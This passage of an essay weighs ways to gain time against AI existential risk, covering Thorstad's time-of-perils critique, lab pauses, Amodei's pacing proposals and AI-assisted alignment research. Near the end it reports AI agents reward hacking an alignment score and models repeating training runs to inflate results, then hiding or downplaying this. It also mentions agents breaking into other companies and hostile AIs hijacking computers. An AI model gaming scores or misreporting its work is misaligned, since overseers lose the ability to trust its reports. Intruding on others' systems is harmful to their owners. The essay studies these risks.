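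| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compared a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and might as well enjoy the time left.

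### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

In the working paper he judged the hypothesis to be probably false, but in the journal version he concluded only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so on the face of it the risk should rise, and anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

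The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad asked how much these could achieve. If a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, it would care about the safety of twenty times as many people, so existential safety would become at most twenty times as important to it. For China or India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the factor would be below seven. But reducing the risk from 20% per century to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

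Moving into space doesn't help much either. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord put all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 over the next century and the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad found it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take control of the whole Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad took an economic argument more seriously. In 2020 Aschenbrenner had proposed that existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, a pattern that some economists find in pollution. Risk rises while a society is getting rich, then falls once it is rich enough to care more about safety than about further consumption. Thorstad replied that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them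 towards it, and Ord considers this a greater danger than natural impacts. Finally, safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

### The replies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that technology raises the hazard rate, and they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. A society can lower the hazard rate by giving up some of its potential consumption. As it gets richer, it values additional consumption less and survival more, so it gives up a growing share. If the benefit of additional consumption declines steeply enough, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and its sum over time is finite. In their illustration, the rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting survival.

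This answers the point about consumption and technology, but not the one about countries leaving the expense to each other. The model has a single planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, whereas one premise of *AGI Ruin* is that the world has no such planner. The model's authors also grant that faster progress can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough, and an AI race among companies and states that can't restrain each other looks very much like such a failure.

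Economic growth can also increase existential risk. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI speeds up the economy but does nothing to reduce this risk. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds roughly the same amount to it every year. Under that assumption, the sum of the hazards grows without limit, and humanity eventually goes extinct.

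Others replied that Thorstad's conclusion required far more confidence than he could have. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven reasons he gave, including cheap, widespread detection of dangerous germs, advanced technology that protects neutral countries from a nuclear winter, local production that can recover from disruption, and aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI. In comments on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Shulman put the chance of reaching some such safe state at more than half. If it were exactly half, the large values in Thorstad's table would fall by about half, and 80 centuries is still a large value. They would fall to the value of a century or less only if one were almost certain that no safe state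 is attainable. Thorstad has conceded that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a strong form of the time of perils hypothesis would restore astronomical value.

Another participant objected to the assumption of constant risk itself. If a basketball team is expected to win 30% of its games and ends up winning most of them, it was probably better than people thought, rather than lucky. Similarly, a civilisation that has survived 79 centuries was probably never in as much danger as it feared. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% per century or zero. The estimated risk for the first century is then 10%. After ten centuries of survival, the estimate for the next one falls to about 2%, and the overall chance of lasting survival never drops below a half.

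The same correction applies to Dewey's model. If alignment is easy, a hundred projects may be hardly more dangerous than one, and if it is very hard, the first few may be fatal. But people in the example don't become any safer. They only learn how dangerous their world was all along, and in half of the cases they die. The correction is a good reason to reject the claim that doom is certain, but it does little to justify leaving the danger alone.

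On balance, the replies defeat the stronger conclusion from 2022. But Thorstad is right that risk won't fall without a cause. Most of Shulman's reasons are technologies that could make people safe, which leaves open who would build them and whether they would arrive before the equivalent weapons.

### Is a drop in AI risk enough?

Ending the acute risk period from AI would still leave humanity a long way from existential security. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks together. If the other risks are independent of AI, eliminating the AI risk would leave a risk of about 7%. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another nine centuries.

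The time-gaining plan needs the total AI risk to stay low from the day of the act until the handover, not just for a single year. If the stable period lasts fifty years and the remaining hazard from AI is 1% a year, the chance of losing everything before the work is finished is about 40%. At 0.1% a year it is about 5%, and at 0.01% about 0.5%. Ord's budget is useful here on a smaller scale. Whoever proposes an act could state the largest total AI risk they would accept before the handover and divide it by the number of years they expect to need. Someone who will accept 5% and wants a century has to get the hazard down to about 0.05% a year.

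Nobody knows how long the work will take, so even a small constant hazard rate is risky, and protection should ideally improve over time. Risks from sources other than AI also continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* observes that an aligned superintelligence could reduce most of them, so delaying it leaves people exposed to synthetic biology and other new technologies for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to raise it if the danger from AI is small. In Ord's figures, AI accounts for the larger part of the risk, which favours delay, though the best length for a delay depends on much more than this comparison.

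After the handover, the requirement becomes strict again. If people then build superintelligence, the AI hazard must fall fast enough that its sum over time is finite, which is existential security with respect to AI alone. Otherwise, the act will only have postponed the catastrophe.

### What could supply the rest

The most popular candidate for achieving existential security is an aligned superintelligence. Thorstad set it aside in a footnote because judging it would take a paper of its own, so he left unanswered what many of his opponents regard as their best argument. One of them described AI as a danger that comes only once, because if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe people out, later AIs will face an equal that had a head start. Shulman went further and imagined AI police enforcing treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

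This assumes that the first superintelligence, or its owner, wants to stop the others and can. In the scenario of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, many people own obedient AIs and nobody has stopped the others. Alignment alone would also not prevent the side effects of rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and warns of a formidable range of challenges besides AI takeover. If that development includes new weapons, people would face them all at once. An aligned superintelligence could therefore provide existential security, but only if somebody had worked out an arrangement for controlling it beforehand. It also can't be used to protect the stable period, since the purpose of that period is to prepare for superintelligence.

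A technological ceiling is a less obvious source of safety. Ord suggested that there may be a limited stock of new man-made risks, so that humanity eventually stops discovering them. This would end the transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies, but not the state risk, which comes from living with existing ones. If existing inventions included a way for a small group to kill everyone, the hazard rate would level off above zero, and a constant hazard eventually ends in catastrophe. People would therefore also need a defence against each dangerous invention.

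A low ceiling on AI in particular would help more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the ways humanity might survive AI into "survival stories". In one of these, scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, so the acute risk period would end without anyone doing anything. AI's progress since 2017 gives little reason to count on this, and no one can create such a barrier.

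That leaves institutions, which people can choose. One of Thorstad's critics thought it likely that humans, with the right flows of information, could organise themselves into a system that corrects its own errors and stays stable through political shocks, but considered this far out of reach at present. Global surveillance is the best-known proposal of this kind, and it has its own dangers. Thorstad allowed that bodies founded to prevent existential catastrophe might last several centuries, but he found it implausible that they or their successors would still be doing that work in millions of years. Existential security might require the work to continue that long, unless something else had reduced the risk by then. During the stable period, the institutions are needed only until the handover, and several centuries could be ample time for that.

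## Short pauses and many small measures

The mildest way to gain time is for the leading developers to stop for a while. This works only until someone outside the pause catches up, so its value depends on how far ahead the leaders are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents the treaty drafted by MIRI's governance team, estimates that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

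They added that it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. The estimates are still useful, because a pause by the leader delays dangerous AI by roughly the time a rival needs to catch up. If the leader stops a year short of building a dangerous AI, and a rival six months behind continues at the leader's former speed, the rival will build it in eighteen months. The leader would have built it in twelve, so the pause delays it by six months.

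### How far behind the followers are

Recent measurements of the gap mostly concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each model's score on an index of general ability and found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several flagship open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch.

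Other estimates vary. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, cited a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model scores about as well on hacking and other cyber skills as closed models did six or seven months earlier. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

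Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. In late October, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis revised its main index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the revision may have exposed a gap in ability that the older benchmarks missed. Nobody can convert 18 points into months of lead, but long and difficult tasks matter most for automating AI research, so the easier tests may make followers look closer than they are.

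A single American company has even less room to pause. In October, Google's best model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's capability index, close behind the two models tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

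None of these figures directly measures how long a pause would last. Kimi's 93 days are the time since the leaders passed Kimi's current level. If its developer has fewer chips and moves half as fast as they did, it will need 186 days to reach the level the leaders are at now, which happens to be close to MIRI's six months. Raschka also notes that the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would lengthen the real gap.

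tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that planners should ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown. Some of China's capability is home-grown, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts see other explanations for their progress too, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reported. A follower that depends on distillation will slow down once it has nothing stronger to copy. A pause by the leaders could then hold for longer than today's lag suggests, especially if they also protected their models from copying.

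There is much less evidence about MIRI's second figure, a couple of years for a pause by both the United States and China, because American and Chinese models dominate the rankings. The figure may be too optimistic, since a laboratory in a third country could start from the published weights of Kimi, which is only about three months behind the frontier. The laboratory would still need chips and skilled researchers to go further.

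### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

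They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

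Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the statement's admission that society may need to buy time, but thought it understated the danger. He asked how security measures would help once an AI was improving itself in earnest, and how oversight would solve the problem. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

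Leaving the letter ambiguous was a reasonable way to get signatures, but it means we can't tell whether the letter passes the handover test. Improving a company's security takes a very different amount of time from making superintelligence safe. The letter also doesn't itself delay AI development. If governments act on it, a later slowdown will take less time to arrange.

### Amodei's waiting period

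In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for developers to slow down now. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into other companies. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

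Amodei saw little point in the pauses proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He thought studying their alignment would be like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models they have, and that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and developers spent that time on alignment. One of the commentators quoted by Mowshowitz changed their mind for a similar reason. They think a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers so much that six more months might decide the outcome.

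*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for a US law. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of the frontier as a whole. To limit self-improvement, it would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days to keep the process "from accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

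Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei called an experiment that might grow longer. The company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. The delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that even a few weeks can be useful to a company with problems to fix.

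The waits add up slowly. If each new generation of models has to wait 60 to 90 days, it takes four to six generations to gain one extra year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. With a 14-day wait, it takes 26. The real gain would be smaller, because a company can keep improving its next model during the wait with its human researchers and older AIs. But a wait could matter more than its length suggests if it broke a rapid feedback loop at the right moment, which seems to be the main thing Amodei wants from it.

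Critics attacked the September proposal on several grounds. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's 14-day wait partly supports his point, since the company adopted it without a law. But that is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its own chief executive recommends, which suggests that a company will do little while its rivals are close behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November outline partly meets this objection by asking Congress to make the rules, though the head of a leading company still wrote the outline.

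In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he considers even the standard that Anthropic holds up to other companies "woefully inadequate", and he objects that Anthropic draws others into the race by trying to lead it. Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His plan therefore depends on a year or two being enough, and if it isn't, the plan has no protection beyond that promise.

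### Many acts instead of one

None of these measures could end the acute risk period alone, but Paul Christiano argues that no single measure has to. He thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, and that searching for one leads to unrealistic stories about the future and an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do.

In his view, aligned AI can reduce the danger gradually. It can advance alignment research, so that the next generation is safer than it would have been. It can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, which gives companies and governments a reason to hold back. And it can use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a hostile AI could hijack millions of computers with security flaws to run copies of itself, but not if aligned AIs have already repaired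 most of the flaws. Similarly, an AI trying to earn money for more computing power will earn less if aligned AIs already do the work cheaply.

One reader compared this to the hope of escaping death through medical progress, where each advance has to keep people alive until the next. The reader also thought the argument depends on how suddenly AI improves. If it jumps to superintelligence in a few weeks, people have to prevent the jump or already have defences that can withstand a superintelligence.

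Andrew Critch also wants many actors to share the work, but he relies more on institutions than on AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* calls this approach a pivotal process. For example, one group of companies might design the emitters for his "AI immune system" while various states install them in their own territory. Critch granted that involving more actors makes coordination harder and that humanity may not succeed. But the change could come piecemeal, and no laboratory would have to alarm its rivals by preparing to act alone.

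Piecemeal construction suits some kinds of protection better than others. Each secured computer is one fewer for a hostile AI to hijack, so half the work brings perhaps half the benefit. Partial coverage helps less with finding and shutting down rogue AIs, because an AI that escapes detection in one country can copy itself to others. Critch's commenters also disagreed about whether the finished system could resist attack. One, who knew computer security well, said that engineers can already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, by using special-purpose hardware, code that nobody can change and several separate computers that check each other. Another replied that a detector of rogue AIs could hardly be built this way, because it would have to process huge amounts of data from unsafe systems and receive regular updates, and such software is hard to protect from a superhuman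 hacker. Even a system that many institutions built together might therefore fail if its detector were hacked.

### When small gains add up

Delays accumulate only if each one arrives before the previous ones run out. Let R₀ be the time left before somebody can build a dangerous AI. Suppose that people pursue one measure after another, that the n-th measure takes a time wₙ to obtain, and that it adds gₙ to the time left. Then

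Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ − wₙ + gₙ, provided that wₙ is no greater than Rₙ₋₁.

If wₙ is greater, the dangerous AI arrives first and the later measures don't matter.

In a hypothetical example, dangerous AI is 12 months away, and alignment will take researchers five years. Governments adopt three measures, each making the next more ambitious.

| Measure | Time to obtain | Time it adds | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
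| Rules for the leading US companies | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| An agreement between the US and China | 12 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| Enforcement in all other countries | 15 months | 24 months | 30 months |

By the end, 36 months have passed and 30 remain, for a total of 66, so researchers finish their work with six months to spare. No single measure would have been enough. But if the second agreement had taken 16 months to negotiate instead of 12, it would have come a month too late, and the 24 months from the third would never have counted.

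Now suppose that each measure takes six months to obtain and delays dangerous AI by only three. The time left falls from 12 months to nine, then six, then three. The fourth measure also takes six months, so the dangerous AI arrives halfway through. If two teams can each obtain such a measure in parallel, they add six months every six months, and the deadline stays a year away as long as they keep finding new measures. They will probably run out, since the easiest ones come first. If the first measure adds six months and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total delay never exceeds a year, however many measures there are.

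Similarly, how much an early gain in safety improves humanity's long-term chances depends on whether it leads to further gains. Suppose the hazard rate is 10% a year and new measures cut it by 30% every year. If this continues indefinitely, humanity has about a 71% chance of lasting survival. If the cuts stop after three years, the rate stays at about 3.4%, and the chance of survival halves roughly every twenty years from then on, even though the early cuts were just as large.

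By this standard, the proposals of 2026 look like weak sources of delay but better preparation for larger measures. A treaty that took a year to negotiate and secured only two or three 90-day waits would lose more time than it gained. Waits that companies adopt within weeks gain more relative to the time spent arranging them, even if the gains are tiny. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies add no time directly, but they would let each side check that the others are keeping their promises. Without such checks, a longer slowdown might take years to negotiate. The tools that the July letter asks for would help in the same way. The value of both the evaluators and the tools therefore depends on whether somebody uses them to obtain the larger measures.

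### Dangers without a good defence

Even with better timing, the gradual approach faces the objection that defenders have to stop every method of attack. Aligned AIs may secure the world's computers and still leave people exposed to an engineered pandemic or a weapon nobody has invented yet. If there are ten independent ways for a hostile AI to destroy humanity and the defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each one, their chance of blocking all ten is about 60%. For some technologies there may be no adequate defence, however much is spent.

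Christiano's side can answer that defence doesn't require a shield against every weapon. Where no shield exists, aligned AIs can help governments negotiate limits on access to the technology and detect violations. A hostile AI also needs laboratories, money and people to carry out its plans, and will have trouble getting them if aligned AIs are more numerous, better equipped and watching for it. Protection at each stage only has to hold against the AIs that exist then, and people may have stronger defenders by the time stronger AIs arrive.

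This is a good answer for weapons that require rare materials or large factories, because governments have some experience controlling those. It is less convincing for anything a small group could make with ordinary equipment and good instructions, since a ban would have to cover almost everyone. Superintelligence itself could become such a technology if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips it requires. Small measures might then be enough in the early years, when only a few large companies and states have to be stopped, but at least one later measure would have to be very large.

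## Speeding up safety research instead of stopping rivals

A careful developer with a short lead can also leave its rivals alone and try to get far more safety research done before they catch up. If researchers could do a century of work in a week, a lead of a few months might be long enough to solve alignment.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital describes an extreme version of this. A limited AI can build machines at the molecular scale, but its developers have kept it from modelling human minds in much detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to build one without simulating whole brains as tests. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times the normal speed of human thought.

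With a six-month lead, each uploaded researcher gets 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 years of working time, or 27 years for each day in the outside world. A laboratory could get as many researcher-years by hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for the same six months, but none of them would have time to spend decades on one idea, discover that it was wrong and start again, as the uploads could.

Yudkowsky counts uploading the fifty researchers as a pivotal act even though their rivals carry on as before. Instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed, the researchers would have practically unlimited time to check their work. He thought this could make the difference between an AI that achieves almost everything of value and one that achieves almost nothing. They would also be the only uploads in existence, rather than one small influence among many.

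Because rivals keep developing AI, the researchers have to finish before the lead runs out, and Arbital acknowledges that they might fail. If they succeed, someone must still use the solution to protect the world. They could build an aligned superintelligence that stops dangerous projects or persuades other developers to abandon them. Building it takes chips and calendar time, but if it takes four months of a six-month lead, the remaining two still give each researcher more than 1,600 subjective years.

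Experiments are a bigger obstacle. A training run that takes a week on ordinary computers would last 192 years for the uploads. If a share w of the work consists of waiting for outside machines, the overall speed-up is

1 / (w + (1 − w)/10,000).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If w is 10%, the speed-up is just under 10, and a six-month lead gives the researchers about five years' worth of progress. If w is 1%, the same lead gives them about fifty years' worth. They get the full 5,000 years only if they can solve alignment almost entirely by thinking, or on computers that keep pace with them.

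The scans are also dangerous. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a scenario in which a brain scan is detailed enough to reveal the brain's algorithms, and somebody quickly uses them to build a misaligned AI. A rival that stole the scans might therefore catch up immediately.

### Cederborg's internal time pressure

Thomas Cederborg argued in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024) that even complete protection from rivals might gain little time. It would remove the external time pressure that competing projects cause, but not the internal time pressure from disputes within the group in charge.

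To isolate internal pressure, he made very generous assumptions about everything else. In his scenario, a group keeps improving a method for enhancing human intelligence and, as a precaution, gives each new version to only a quarter of its members. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from other projects and keeps everyone calm, rational and sane. It also guarantees that any AI they launch will pursue exactly the goal they choose. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own judgement. A majority can also take away members' votes, in case the enhancement has harmful side effects.

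A popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goal already exists, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it. The group plans to keep enhancing itself and to study the proposal for as long as necessary. Then the newest generation realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may disenfranchise it, and it would lose its say over how the AI interprets people's wishes and settles disagreements, and over who can switch the AI off. The next generation will probably have different values again. So the newest generation tries to persuade the others to launch the sovereign AI quickly. It can use arguments that may well be true, such as that the AI running their environment might manipulate them, or that a future generation could hide a change in its values.

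A proposed goal for an AI could have a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg points out that choosing a good goal takes different skills from making an AI pursue it, just as predicting how the Moon programme will affect society takes different skills from putting a man on the Moon. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more. In this version, simulated delegates negotiate on people's behalf. This gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and Cederborg thinks the result would be far worse than extinction. The flaw went unnoticed for years, although the proposal was prominent.

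In his other scenario, ordinary people control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. A large majority supports one goal, but a minority with different values grows every year. Suppose support for the goal is 72% and falls by half a percentage point a year (these figures are invented). The majority would lose the power to launch after about eleven years, even if the protection from rivals lasted longer. It may decide to launch with its own goal before that goal has been studied enough, because it prefers this to a well-studied goal chosen by somebody else.

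### What the argument depends on

In both scenarios, a group expects to lose power, the launch is irreversible, the rules allow the group to act first, and it has a goal that seems good enough. The scenario with the enhanced researchers also requires a hidden change of values and a successful campaign. The newest generation makes up a quarter of the group, so it has to win over more than a third of the others. They have no rivals to fear and good reason to question the urgency. Cederborg concedes that the newest generation might simply confess. The shrinking majority scenario is more convincing because it requires nothing more unusual than a gradual change in public opinion.

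Better rules could remove much of the pressure. For example, the limited AI could require two votes thirty years apart. But a majority that expects to shrink would oppose that rule, so somebody would have to adopt it before anyone knew which side would benefit, and then make it impossible to repeal. That would mean making a lasting decision about the future before the calm period had begun.

Cederborg presents his scenarios as possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. He argues that anyone who thinks the study of alignment goals can safely wait must be confident that they have foreseen and prevented every such path. The scenarios are a good reason to start early, since a flaw found in advance might stop a rushed launch, but they don't show that a group in charge would usually rush.

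Running researchers faster also speeds up their disputes, so it doesn't relieve internal pressure. Ignoring delays from experiments, they can work until their lead over rivals runs out or a dispute forces a decision, whichever happens first. At a 10,000-fold speed-up, a six-month lead gives them 5,000 years on their own clock. If the group holds together for only thirty of those years, its work ends after about 26 hours in the outside world. No government has lasted anywhere near 5,000 years, so for Arbital's uploads, a dispute would probably force a decision before the lead ran out.

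Cederborg originally called his essay "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". One commenter objected that an act that doesn't gain plenty of time isn't pivotal. Another, Martin Randall, answered that Arbital's definition also covers acts that drastically raise the chance of success, and that the uploaded researchers are one of its examples. Cederborg agreed with Randall but changed the title anyway, because the word "pivotal" implied that launching the limited AI had been good for humanity. He had meant to leave that open, since stopping the rivals also makes it more likely that somebody successfully launches an AI with a terrible goal.

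Randall is right about the definition, but Arbital calls the uploading pivotal because it gives the researchers time to check their work, and internal pressure could take that time away. Another commenter pointed out that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act will be pivotal. Anyone who proposes to gain time should therefore explain how the people in charge will avoid rushing, as well as how far behind their rivals are.

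### AI systems as alignment researchers

Nobody can yet run a copy of a researcher's mind on a computer, but AI developers are already trying to speed up safety research with AI. Anthropic says automating alignment research is becoming more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research can't keep pace otherwise.

The best results so far come from tasks with a fixed score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a weak AI model taught a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the student did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reported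 that the winning method brought no gain on a production model. The agents also found ways to game the score (reward hacking), according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026).

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a follow-up in which agents trained models to stop deceiving people, flattering them or complying with jailbreaks. The best of the agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop one idea each. The result still shows that AI can do useful safety work once people have identified a fault and built a test for it.

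Solving alignment also requires researchers to decide which questions to ask and to recognise when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested these skills by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

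The agents did all the engineering, and their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped their best ideas after small, poorly designed experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

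Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) avoided part of this problem by measuring performance. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. It compared their inventions with a recent human one, unknown to both models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

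The models also misrepresented their work. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its report. People therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time automation saves.

Newer models have since come out. GPT-6 Astra did best on Epoch's task, but it didn't match the human technique, even though it had probably memorised it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on a wider set of Epoch's everyday tasks, including planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two newest models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But the failures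 from July and October may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse on their test a year earlier, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Why faster research may not be enough

Unlike Arbital's uploads, today's AI models are available to everyone, including people trying to build more powerful AI. Suppose that at today's pace, solving alignment would take ten years and building dangerous AI would take three. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, alignment takes two years and dangerous AI about seven months. Alignment still takes about 3.3 times as long, so to finish first, safety researchers need a speed-up more than 3.3 times as large as the one for research on dangerous AI.

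AI may well speed up safety research less than it speeds up capabilities research. AI improves fastest at work with a clear measure of success, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the Kirgis team, gives making AI systems more efficient as an example. An automatic test can show that a model runs faster, but no test can show that a superintelligence would be safe. The same essay doubts that progress on measurable tasks will lead to an explosion in AI capabilities, because the parts of research that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest. If so, rivals would arrive later, but the same bottleneck would also slow alignment research.

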